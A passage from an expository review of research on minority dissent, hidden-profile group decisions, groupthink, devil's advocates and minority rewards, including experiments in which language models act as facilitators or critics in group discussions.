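Baker and Petty (1994) tested this explanation with messages to students about tuition fees. They compared strong and weak arguments, since someone who reads carefully should find the strong ones much more convincing. When a message called for higher fees, the quality of its arguments mattered more if a majority supported it. When a message called for lower fees, quality mattered more if only a minority supported it. Students read more carefully when they were surprised to find their own view in the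 minority.

Surprise does not explain everything. Erb and colleagues (2002) found that people who already opposed a message examined it more carefully when it came from a minority, while people with moderate views examined it more carefully when it came from a majority. More importantly, these experiments measured how closely people examined a message, but Nemeth's theory is about whether they consider alternatives the message doesn't mention. For example, someone surprised by a colleague's objection to a candidate might read it twice without considering a third candidate.

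De Dreu and De Vries (1993) gave students arguments for a university entrance exam, then measured their opinions about the exam and about a related question, whether student grants should depend on academic achievement. Under some conditions, a majority's arguments influenced opinions about the exam more than a minority's did. A minority's arguments had more influence on opinions about grants, but only when students had to divide 100 points between the minority's position and their own. When students could rate the two positions separately, they could more easily ignore the minority.

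De Vries, De Dreu and colleagues (1996), in *Majority and minority influence*, made this into a general rule. Majority support is enough to make people think about a message, but they think carefully about a minority's message only when it is hard to ignore. If so, dissent may lead to divergent thinking but does not do so automatically.

### When people take dissent seriously

In 2008 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues proposed the *motivated information processing* model, a broader account of how groups use information. *The creating force of minority dissent* (2008) applies it to minorities. According to the model, dissent leads to creativity and innovation when members of the majority are both motivated enough to put effort into understanding the issue (*epistemic motivation*) and more concerned with the group's success than with their own.

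A panel member who wants to go home will not think much about an objection. One who thinks hard about it but mainly wants a favourite candidate to win may spend the effort on rebutting it, which could explain why people in Smith, Tindale and Dugoni's groups thought of new arguments for their own side.

As with Moscovici's minorities, people can dismiss dissent more easily if they can blame it on the dissenters themselves. De Dreu and Beersma give the example of a design team of five men and three women in which two members want to try a new way of finding clients. If both are women, the others may put their view down to a "female bias". The same proposal is harder to explain away if it comes from one man and one woman.

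De Dreu and West (2000) studied when dissent leads to innovation, using 21 self-managed teams at a Dutch parcel service and 28 teams from various organisations. Teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, especially when their members took a large part in decisions. This suggests that original ideas are of little use until a group examines them and puts the good ones into practice. But the researchers did not control how much dissent each team had, so innovative teams may have had more to disagree about.

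Dissent also has costs that an experiment with strangers can easily miss. In *The impact of minority dissent on groups’ cognitive complexity*, Curşeu, Schruijer and Boroş (2012) describe how dissent can improve the majority's thinking but can also lead to rejection and personal conflict. They argue that groups handle information best when they limit this rejection and conflict.

### How much a wrong dissenter helps

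In *Minority Influence Theory*, Nemeth (2010) still makes the strong claim that dissenters stimulate divergent thought "even when they are wrong". Much of the evidence for the theory cannot test this, because the dissent was neither right nor wrong. For example, it concerned which words someone noticed first, or whether a country should have an official language.

The hidden-figures experiment tests the effect of mistaken dissent, since some of its minorities chose a figure that did not contain the standard. The experiment on word associations does too, since its minority called blue stimuli green. *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving* (Martin and Hewstone, 1999) reports a third test. Participants read a problem with one of three solutions, one of which was better than the others, and learned whether a majority or a minority supported it. They then solved a second problem with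 a similar structure. Participants who had read a minority's solution were more likely to find the best answer to the second problem, whichever solution the minority had supported.

That is good evidence for Nemeth's claim about minorities, and it comes from researchers outside her group. But the same experiment contradicted her claim that majorities make people think convergently, because participants were no more likely to carry the majority's solution over to the second problem.

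Wider thinking does not always help. Peterson and Nemeth (1996) found in *Focus versus flexibility* that a majority can improve performance on a task that requires people to concentrate on one of two dimensions. For example, a panel checking whether candidates hold a required licence would gain little from looking at the question in new ways.

These experiments establish that a mistaken minority can lead individuals to better or more original answers. They do not show how often this would happen on a panel, whose members must reach one verdict and may have sides to defend. The people who found extra figures on the slides only had to report them to an experimenter. A panel member who notices something new because of a mistaken objection still has to tell the others, and the others have to use it.

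## How disagreement brings unshared facts into discussion

Only the fifth member of the hiring panel had noticed that the referee was evasive, and because this member kept quiet, the panel never heard one point against the first candidate. But the others may each have noticed something too, and their observations may together favour a candidate whom none of them prefers. Psychologists use the term *hidden profile* for a task like this, in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that different members hold separately.

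In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had a profile of ten facts, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. Students in a pretest had rated the facts as similar in importance.

| | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
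|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members have | 4 good | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Facts that only one member has | 6 bad | 6 good |
| What each member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| All the facts together | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

If the three members each count good and bad points, they will all rank A, B and D ahead of C. All three can reason well and still agree on the wrong candidate. In a pretest, 62 of the 71 students who saw all 40 facts chose C, compared with 9 of the 83 who saw only one member's share.

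Asking everyone to choose before hearing the others does not work here, though it would have revealed every test result in the drug example. Nobody's own facts favour C, so if the three members vote in secret, they will probably all name wrong candidates. They have to tell one another what they know as well as whom they prefer.

### Choosing a student president

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the experiment that started this line of research. In it, 228 students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones. Candidates B and C each had four good points and four bad ones, and the rest of each description was neutral.

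In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. A third set of groups received the same slanted facts about A, but two members' facts favoured B and the other two's favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected these groups to start out divided and therefore to share more of what they knew.

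| How the facts were distributed | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all of them | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Hidden profile, everyone's facts favoured B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Hidden profile, half favoured B and half C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Only 18% of all the groups with a hidden profile chose A. The rate was 12% when members had conflicting facts and 24% when they did not. This difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In all seven groups that chose A, at least two of the four members had preferred A from the start, so discussion did not lead any group to A when A had little initial support.

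The experimenters had told everyone that other members might have different facts, but discussion still mostly strengthened the preferences people brought with them. In the groups whose facts favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. Members of groups with hidden profiles also remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion than before, although most had already read those points. Their memory for the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from one another, did not reliably improve.

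### Two ways to miss the answer

Groups can fail at a hidden profile by bargaining over their first preferences instead of discussing the facts. Members say whom they favour and settle on the candidate with the most support. This is quick, and it works well enough when most people's preferences are sound. In a hidden profile, most first preferences are wrong, so the group agrees too early on a wrong candidate. In one of the groups choosing a pilot, the three members named their favourites, found that they agreed, and ended the discussion without mentioning any facts.

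Groups that do discuss the facts can fail because they talk mostly about the ones every member already knows. One reason is probability. Suppose each of three members mentions 40% of the facts they know. A fact that only one person knows then has a 40% chance of coming up. A fact that everyone knows has a 78% chance, because it stays out of the discussion only if all three leave it out (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%). In a group of five, its chance would be 92%, while a fact that only one person knows would still have a 40% chance.

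People also tend to mention facts that support their own choice. Stasser and Titus thought that such facts come to mind more easily, and that members feel expected to argue for their favourite. The good points about pilot C are therefore less likely to come up, because only one person knows each of them and they contradict what almost everybody prefers. Members can't deliberately pick out the unshared facts either, because nobody knows which facts are unshared until someone mentions them.

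Both tendencies appeared in recordings of the groups choosing a pilot. The groups mentioned 79% of the facts that everybody had and 55% of those that only one member had. Once mentioned, a fact was repeated more often if everyone had known it beforehand, and members more often repeated facts that supported their own preference.

Discussing facts that everyone already knows may not improve a group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided.

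### What changes when members disagree

If bargaining and one-sided discussion are the problem, disagreement should help with both. Members who want different candidates can't settle the matter by comparing preferences, and the facts that support one person's favourite may count against another's. This is hard to test because a group with varied opinions is also more likely to include someone who is right, and a better decision might be due to that person rather than to the disagreement.

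Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed the pilot-selection task to separate these explanations. Because there were three wrong candidates and three members in each group, all the members could disagree without any of them being right. The students studied their own share of the facts, gave back the sheets and privately wrote down whom they preferred. The experimenters then used these preferences to form the groups. They told every group that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they required a unanimous decision. Members of successful groups entered a draw for music vouchers. The analysis included 135 groups.

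| Group | Chose C |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

In 12 groups of three, all the members initially preferred a wrong candidate, but after arguing they chose one whom none of them had supported. Many models of group decisions rule this out because they predict the outcome only from members' initial preferences. Groups split two against one succeeded about as often as groups in which all three members preferred different candidates.

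This is the most direct evidence so far that a mistaken dissenter can improve a group's decision, but it is not very strong. If one more of the agreeing groups had chosen C, the difference between 7% and 26% would no longer have been statistically significant. And 26% is about how often groups would pick C if they chose among the four candidates at random. Disagreement kept these groups from doing much worse than chance, but nearly three-quarters of them still chose the wrong pilot.

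A dissenter who was right helped much more. Like their colleagues, these dissenters had each seen three good and three bad points about C, so they could not have proved their case from their own facts. Yet C won in 62% of these groups, compared with the third expected if a candidate's chance of winning matched their share of supporters. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that a group can create proof through discussion, by combining its members' facts into a case that none of them could have made alone.

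### Following the effect through the discussion

In the recordings, groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Members of groups that disagreed also learned more from one another. When they wrote down all they could remember afterwards, each group's lists included nine or ten facts that a member had not known before the discussion, compared with about five in groups that agreed.

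Groups that disagreed also had less one-sided discussions. The researchers measured how much groups favoured shared facts and facts that suited the speaker, on a scale where 0.5 means no bias and 1 means complete bias. The average was 0.55 for groups that disagreed and 0.63 for groups that agreed.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. They estimated how strongly disagreement over wrong candidates predicted a correct choice, before and after accounting for how much each group had talked about C. The coefficient for disagreement fell from 0.235 to 0.063, which was no longer reliably different from zero. So these groups seem to have chosen better because they talked more about C.

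It is less obvious why groups that disagreed talked more about C even when nobody wanted C. The researchers measured how much each group said about the other three candidates, leaving out C so that the explanation would not be circular. How much they said about those three explained all of the extra discussion of C. The reduction in bias explained only part of it, and added nothing once the researchers included the amount of discussion. People arguing about A and B apparently went through more of what they knew about everyone, including C.

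Groups with a supporter of C reached the answer more directly. They mentioned 77% of the facts about C, although they did not talk more overall than other groups that disagreed. Groups that disagreed without such a supporter mentioned 58%, and groups that agreed mentioned 46%.

This analysis can't establish which came first. A group that has begun to suspect that C is the best candidate will naturally talk more about C. There is also evidence that longer discussion is not enough. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which groups discussed more without deciding better, and think that discussion must also be less biased. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, gave 44 groups a hidden profile about candidates for a university post. The 23 groups that chose correctly typically talked for 9.3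 minutes and the others for 8.2, with no clear difference between them.

The results also fit poorly with Moscovici's and Nemeth's theories, in which a minority changes how the majority thinks. According to these theories, when two members disagreed with one, the pair should have become more open to new facts than the person who opposed them. But the researchers found no difference between them in the facts they mentioned or repeated, or in what they learned. However, two people in a group of three may hardly think of themselves as a majority, and members can change sides several times during a discussion.

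### How far the result reaches

The researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random. They put people with the same wrong preference together whenever they could, because such groups rarely form by chance, and they had to wait for students who preferred C. Those students may have differed from the rest in other ways, for example by reading more carefully or caring more about C's strengths. Such differences may explain part of the 62%.

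The unanimity rule may matter even more for real panels. A lone dissenter in these groups could hold up the decision until the other two had explained themselves. Under majority rule, two members could have outvoted the third in the first minute. The groups also had no time limit, and members knew that a best answer existed and that their colleagues had facts they lacked, all advantages that the hiring panel does not have.

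An earlier experiment from the same research group found less benefit from a single dissenter. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had groups of three choose a professor from three candidates. None of the groups that began in agreement chose the best candidate, and only 5% of those with one dissenter did, compared with 50% of the groups in which all three members preferred different candidates. But when three members prefer three different candidates, one of them must already prefer the best one, so the experiment could not show whether the disagreement itself had helped. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, the best professor had a smaller lead over the other candidates than the best pilot did, so a group had to bring up more facts before it could see who was best. A single dissenter may provoke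 enough discussion when the best option is fairly clear, but not when the options are close.

The two experiments also suggest why Stasser and Titus found no benefit. They had tried to create disagreement by handing out conflicting facts, but people don't always draw the intended conclusion from what they read. Brodbeck and colleagues calculated that at most 15 of the 57 groups in the student president experiment had the pattern of preferences the experimenters wanted, so many of the other groups may have disagreed very little. The groups that did divide as planned had two members on each side, and people may argue differently when they have an ally.

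### Work teams

Researchers can seldom check the decisions of teams in real organisations against one correct answer, so they usually measure something else, such as innovation. De Dreu and West found that dissent was associated with innovation only in teams whose members took a large part in decisions. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that this is because disagreement helps when people respond to it by telling one another what they know, and they have little reason to do so if a manager decides alone.

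Schulz-Hardt and colleagues include this research among studies that relied on people's ratings of their own groups afterwards. They call for experiments partly because someone who believes that good teams argue may remember more argument in a team that did well.

Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998) found experimentally that when a leader's own facts favoured the wrong option, groups decided better if the leader invited participation than if the leader directed them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that directive leaders discourage disagreement, so nobody corrects the leader's mistake. They also cite Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), who found that groups with a norm of critical discussion did better on hidden profiles.

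A norm of critical thinking or a leader who invites contributions might even replace disagreement, by getting people who agree to discuss a question as though they didn't. This would be useful to a board that decides many different questions, because nobody can pick new members for each one to ensure disagreement. A group can also appoint someone to disagree. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that this improved groups' decisions but increased personal conflict.

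### When the facts come out but the choice stays the same

In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups are much more likely to choose correctly when every member starts with all the facts, and that groups decide better when they discuss more of their unshared facts. Someone who makes sure that every member contributes might therefore be enough, without a dissenter.

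In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested this with 281 online groups of five. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice given all 30 facts, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message reminding them to share what they knew, and some had a facilitator who encouraged everyone to speak and kept track of the pros and cons. The facilitator was either a sixth participant or the language model GPT-4o, which posted at least every 90 seconds. Neither was given any of the facts beforehand.

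The last column of the table shows how many groups would have chosen Eldoron if they had simply counted the good and bad points they had mentioned.

| Help | Extra facts mentioned | Every member added a new fact | Chose Eldoron | Would have chosen it by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Reminder | 1.3 | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 30% | 47% |
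| Language model | 2.9 | 61% | 23% | 63% |

The language model drew out more facts than any other kind of help, mainly by naming people who had said little and asking them to contribute. Members did not find the task harder or like their group less, but the groups did not make better choices. The differences in the last two columns could all be due to chance.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much more capable, but a better model with the same instructions might not have done better, because a shortage of facts was only part of the problem. Alsobay and colleagues cite the information systems researcher Alan Dennis's point that giving a group information does not make it think. In 63% of the groups that the model assisted, the facts already in the chat favoured Eldoron, yet only 23% chose it. What members had said about Myloria, their first favourite, was almost twice as strongly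 related to the final choice as what they had said about Eldoron.

Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, showed that people working alone can also miss the best candidate, even when they have all the facts. Sixteen people read one group member's list of facts about three candidates for a professorship and recorded their preference. They then received the other two lists, which gave them all the facts a group discussion could have provided. Only four switched to the best candidate. Another 18 people received all three lists before forming a preference, and 14 of them chose the best candidate.

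A first preference seems to affect how people judge whatever they learn next. According to Faulmüller and colleagues, people readily accept a fact that fits their preference but look for weaknesses in one that contradicts it, and find them. They can do this without trying to protect their pride or win. If each person has a 25% chance of seeing past a first preference, all three members of a group will fail to do so 42% of the time. The researchers therefore concluded that almost half of groups would miss the answer even if members exchanged every fact and coordinated perfectly.

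Repetition makes this worse, because members of a group repeat shared facts most often, so these facts may count several times in everyone's judgement. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) played 84 people a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, while B had three of each. But the recording mentioned B's good points seven times in total, and each of D's bad points twice. People who judged the applicants without any repetition gave D 60 out of 100 and B 46. Those who heard the repetitions gave D 55 and B 56. Listeners who were warned to ignore repetition still gave D 55 and B 60.

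*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) presents a model of how groups can outperform their members, which distinguishes between discussing information and processing it. Both must be thorough and unbiased. Alsobay's facilitator improved the discussion but did little to change how members weighed what they heard. Disagreement may affect both, because a person who has to answer a colleague's argument can't ignore it. However, the pilot experiment did not measure how members judged one another's facts.

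These findings complicate the advice to write down a rating before anyone speaks. Deutsch and Gerard showed that writing first protects people's judgements from a majority. In a hidden profile, it may also commit them to a preference based on too few facts. To avoid this, members of the hiring panel could first write down what they noticed about each candidate, without choosing one. They could then read one another's notes and rate the candidates privately before arguing. The others would then see the fifth member's note about the referee before they had a favourite to defend.

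## Getting dissent: volunteers, appointed critics and rewards

Every benefit described so far depends on somebody disagreeing, and people have good reasons not to. In a cascade, someone who follows their own evidence is usually less accurate than someone who copies others. In a face-to-face group, the other members may also turn against a dissenter.

### What happens to someone who holds out

For *Deviation, rejection, and communication* (1951), Schachter set up 32 student clubs to study how groups treat a dissenting member. Each club discussed Johnny Rocco, a fictional juvenile delinquent, and most members wanted to treat him leniently. Three people in each club were confederates. One agreed with the majority from the start. Another, the "deviate", argued for harsh discipline and never gave way. The third sided with the deviate at first and gradually moved to the majority's position.

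Macmillan Learning's *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent* describes how members argued with the deviate at first, then ignored him, and later said they disliked him. When Schachter asked whom they would keep if the club had to shrink, they ranked the deviate well below the other two confederates. The confederate who had changed his mind to agree with the group was nearly as welcome as the one who had agreed all along.

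Groups apparently forgive disagreement that doesn't last, but Moscovici's experiments suggest that a minority has to persist to have much influence. The group is also worse off when members stop answering the deviate, because they no longer have to give their reasons.

FORRT's entry on Schachter lists a 2014 replication by Wesselmann and colleagues with mixed results. Participants again voted against the deviate, but the effect was smaller. The researchers could not reproduce Schachter's finding that members gave the deviate worse committee jobs. The pattern of who talked to whom leaned in the same direction as the original.

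### Members who already disagree

The simplest way to get dissent is to make it easier for members who already have doubts to voice them. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* (Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor, 2017) examined whether a group's treatment of its members affects what it gains from dissent. The participants were 537 students at a Dutch university who worked in 92 groups for a semester. At the end, each group arranged 20 course concepts on a large sheet of paper and drew and labelled the links between them.

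The researchers scored a map's complexity by multiplying the number of links by the number of kinds of link, then dividing by the number of concepts. A map with 20 concepts and 26 links of three kinds would score 3.9, about the average. Each student then rated how often one or two members had expressed completely different ideas, and how far the group had accepted his or her own contributions.

Groups with more dissent made more complex maps, but only where members felt accepted. In highly accepting groups, each extra point on the dissent scale was associated with 1.50 more points of complexity. The figure was 0.87 in groups with average acceptance and 0.25 in the least accepting groups, where it could easily be chance. The result for average groups is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left the proportion of women out of the calculation.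 Students also filled in the questionnaire after making the map, so a group that was pleased with its work may have remembered the discussion as friendlier than it was.

Groups that reported more dissent tended to report less acceptance, so the best combination, high dissent with high acceptance, doesn't come about by itself. Curşeu and colleagues explain acceptance partly through "idiosyncrasy credits", the goodwill that members earn by conforming and spend when they dissent. They cite an experiment in which dissenters had the most influence if they had first gone along with the majority, which conflicts with Moscovici's advice to be consistent from the start. In earlier work, Curşeu and colleagues also found that a group's thinking can improve after a dissenter leaves, apparently because the group keeps the dissenter's ideas but no longer feels threatened.

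An organisation can also invite an outsider who really disagrees and doesn't have to work with the group afterwards. From 1587 the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Church later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that his criticism led it to examine the evidence more closely.

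### Groupthink and its remedy

If nobody disagrees and no outsider is available, a group can appoint a member to argue against the favoured option, whatever that member believes. In modern use, this critic is called a *devil's advocate*. The psychologist Irving Janis recommended the practice as a remedy for *groupthink*, in which members' wish to agree overrides their judgement of the alternatives.

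Janis developed the idea of groupthink in the 1970s and early 1980s from histories of American foreign policy, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. According to Janis, groupthink is most likely when a close-knit group is under stress, cut off from outside advice and led by someone who makes a preference known early. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take one another's silence for agreement. They pressure anyone who objects, and some shield the leader from unwelcome information. The hiring panel's discussion had several of these features, although its members were not under great threat.

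Janis advised leaders to withhold their own preference at first, ask everyone for objections, consult outsiders and give at least one member the role of devil's advocate at every meeting. After reaching a decision, the group should meet again to air remaining doubts. Janis also saw that appointing a critic can become a ritual. Colleagues who expect an objection can listen to it politely and carry on. President Johnson is said to have greeted Bill Moyers, an aide who had doubts about Vietnam, with "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

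Janis's account of groupthink has held up only in part. He chose cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find faults in the discussions that led to disasters. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues checked the theory against historians' descriptions of the same kinds of decision. Poor leadership and procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but close ties among members and outside threats did not. In a later analysis of historical decisions, cited by Klocke (2007), Peterson and colleagues found that top management teams that were more open to outside information made better decisions, which supports part of Janis's remedy. The researchers also found some signs of groupthink in successful teams, so the symptoms are a poor test of whether a group is about to make a mistake.

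### Does a devil's advocate help?

The advice to appoint a critic could be sound even if Janis was wrong about the causes of groupthink, and researchers have tested it separately. Charles Schwenk reviewed the experiments in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

The usual comparison in this research was with an "expert-based" approach, in which people receive a recommendation that nobody challenges. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, note that groups had performed better with either devil's advocacy or *dialectical inquiry*, where the critic also presents a rival plan, than with expert-based approaches. In a planning exercise with middle managers, groups that used either technique made better decisions than groups told to seek consensus, but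 their members were less willing to accept those decisions.

A critic may point out what is wrong with a plan without helping anyone fix it, and a critic's effect also depends on who is in the group. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. Devil's advocate groups whose members tended to think in simple terms made the worst recommendations and shared the work least equally.

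### The same words from a believer and from an actor

Nemeth had long doubted that an appointed critic could replace a real dissenter, and began testing this with students at Berkeley in 1998. In the first experiment, published in 2001, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, choosing among eight ranges from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everybody favoured less than $150,000, as Nemeth had expected from earlier tests.

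The messages each participant received from the other three came from a script. In one condition, all three agreed with the participant. In another, one of them argued for a high award and appeared to believe it. In the third, that person made the same arguments, but only because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers recorded whether each thought was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something they had read, and which side it favoured.

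According to Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health, participants who had faced the real dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, on both sides of the issue. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than those who had faced the real dissenter, which Nemeth calls *bolstering*. The devil's advocate was meant to show people the weaknesses of their view, but they seem to have used the criticism to convince themselves that they had been right.

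Participants may have assumed that the devil's advocate didn't believe the arguments. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. Some participants did not know what the devil's advocate thought. Others knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, and a third group knew that the advocate sincerely held the minority view. A fourth group faced a dissenter whom nobody had asked to play a role. The dissenting comments were the same in all four conditions.

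Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the real dissenter scored highest on a measure combining the number and quality of their solutions. What people knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion made no difference. Even an advocate known to hold the view they argued did not have the same effect as a dissenter who had spoken up unasked.

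The last comparison is the most puzzling, because both people held the same belief and gave the same reasons for it. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind, and that the role hides the speaker's courage. Schachter's clubs make the point about courage plausible. Someone who objects without being asked risks being disliked, so the objection shows how much the issue matters to them, while an appointed critic runs less risk because objecting is their job.

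The experiments are well controlled, but they leave out most of what happens in a meeting. Participants could not see the dissenter's face or ask questions the script did not cover, and the dissenter could not adapt arguments to the discussion, as a critic on a real panel can. There was also no correct award for pain and suffering, so the first experiment could not show whether balanced thinking led to a better decision.

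### Why the findings disagree

Schwenk's review and Nemeth's experiments seem to give opposite advice about devil's advocates because they make different comparisons. Schwenk examined whether people do better with an appointed critic than with no critic, while Nemeth mainly examined whether they do as well with an appointed critic as with a real dissenter. An appointed critic can be better than none and still be a poor substitute for a real dissenter.

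Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They used people's existing preferences to form groups of three that either agreed from the start or included a real minority, and gave some groups of each kind a devil's advocate. Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already favour, so the researchers looked at which additional information each group asked for. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did.

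These results suggest that real disagreement generally works better than an appointed critic, and an appointed critic better than no dissent. How much better real disagreement works probably depends on what the group is missing. If a plan has a flaw that anyone can verify once it is mentioned, the critic's sincerity should matter little. But if members need a reason to doubt their own judgement, they can learn only from the appointed critic's argument, because the fact that the critic objects is no more informative than an anticonformist's vote.

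The order also helps explain why groups formed from people with different preferences, none of whom had been asked to disagree, did better in the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues.

### Language models as critics

A language model can act as devil's advocate without becoming unpopular or getting tired of the role. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tried this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), with groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The groups also saw forecasts from a separate AI system, which the researchers had deliberately trained on unrepresentative data. Its forecasts were right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% for Black defendants with few earlier offences.

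The critic was GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. In some groups it challenged the AI forecast, and in others it challenged the majority's opinion. It either asked a few questions at the start or responded to members throughout. The version that challenged the forecast throughout helped groups rely on the forecast more appropriately, though mainly in cases like those in the forecasting system's training data. The versions that challenged the majority had no significant effect on how appropriately groups relied on the forecast.

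Members who worked with the most effective critic made the best decisions but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. A manager who asked them whether the critic had helped might therefore have removed the critic.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), the critic had a smaller part, but the groups' decisions clearly improved. The experiment used GPT-5 and 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, all members saw the same four ratings, and each member also saw two that nobody else had. This was a hidden profile, but the members' own facts pointed to different candidates.

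Whenever someone posted a message, the model gave a score out of 100 for how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It took the highest-scoring action if the score was above 70. Arguing for an alternative scored highly when members agreed quickly and raised no objections. The model had no access to the ratings, so it could not steer the group towards the answer. In some groups it wrote to everybody, and in others it wrote to each member privately.

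Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether the messages were public or private. When the messages were public, members also revealed more of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to the criticism. Most participants saw a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, and the experiment did not test the two separately. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously and sent nearly 60% more messages of agreement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping members agree on an answer that two of them had already found.

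The facilitator tested by Alsobay and colleagues brought out more facts but did not improve decisions. Córdova and colleagues think their design may have worked better because it intervened only when the discussion needed it. The tasks also differed. In the experiment with the fictional cities, everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city, while the members in Córdova and colleagues' study started with reasons to disagree. A model that manages disagreement well may be much less useful to a group whose members already agree.

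### Paying people to be right when others are wrong

A group can also try to encourage dissent by rewarding it. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) proposes a *minority reward*, which a person earns only by being right when fewer than half of the others are.

In their model, a group forecasts an event with two possible outcomes, such as whether a company's profits will rise. The outcome depends on n factors, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1):

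outcome = sign of (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ)

Here x is the direction a factor points and β is its importance. Each person can watch only one factor and votes the way it points. The group's forecast is the majority vote. People who earn little copy higher earners' choice of factor.

Suppose 100 people forecast a company's profits and four factors matter, each equally likely to point up or down. Exports count double, while wages, energy prices and interest rates count once each. Exports predict the result correctly 87.5% of the time, failing only when the other three factors point the opposite way. Each of the other factors predicts it correctly 62.5% of the time. The table shows how many people rely on each factor under three ways of paying them, assuming that those who leave exports divide evenly among the other factors.

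| What earns money | People watching exports | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct forecast, at a fixed rate | 100 | 87.5% |
| Any correct forecast, with a fixed sum shared among those who are right | About 72 | 87.5% |
| A correct forecast when most people are wrong | Fewer than 50 | 100% |

When people are paid at a fixed rate, watching exports pays best, so everybody does it. When they share a fixed sum instead, some switch to other factors, because when exports mislead, they split the money among only a few. But the 72 who still watch exports outvote the rest, so the group makes the same mistakes as before.

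Under the minority reward, people who watch exports earn nothing, because whenever they are right, so is the majority. The others earn money one time in eight, when exports mislead. People therefore keep switching away from exports until those still watching them can no longer outvote the rest. From then on the group is always right, even though its average member is right only about 75% of the time, down from 87.5%. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) describes the same trade-off when people decide one after another. Competitive rewards can prevent cascades and make the majority more accurate, while making individuals somewhat less accurate.

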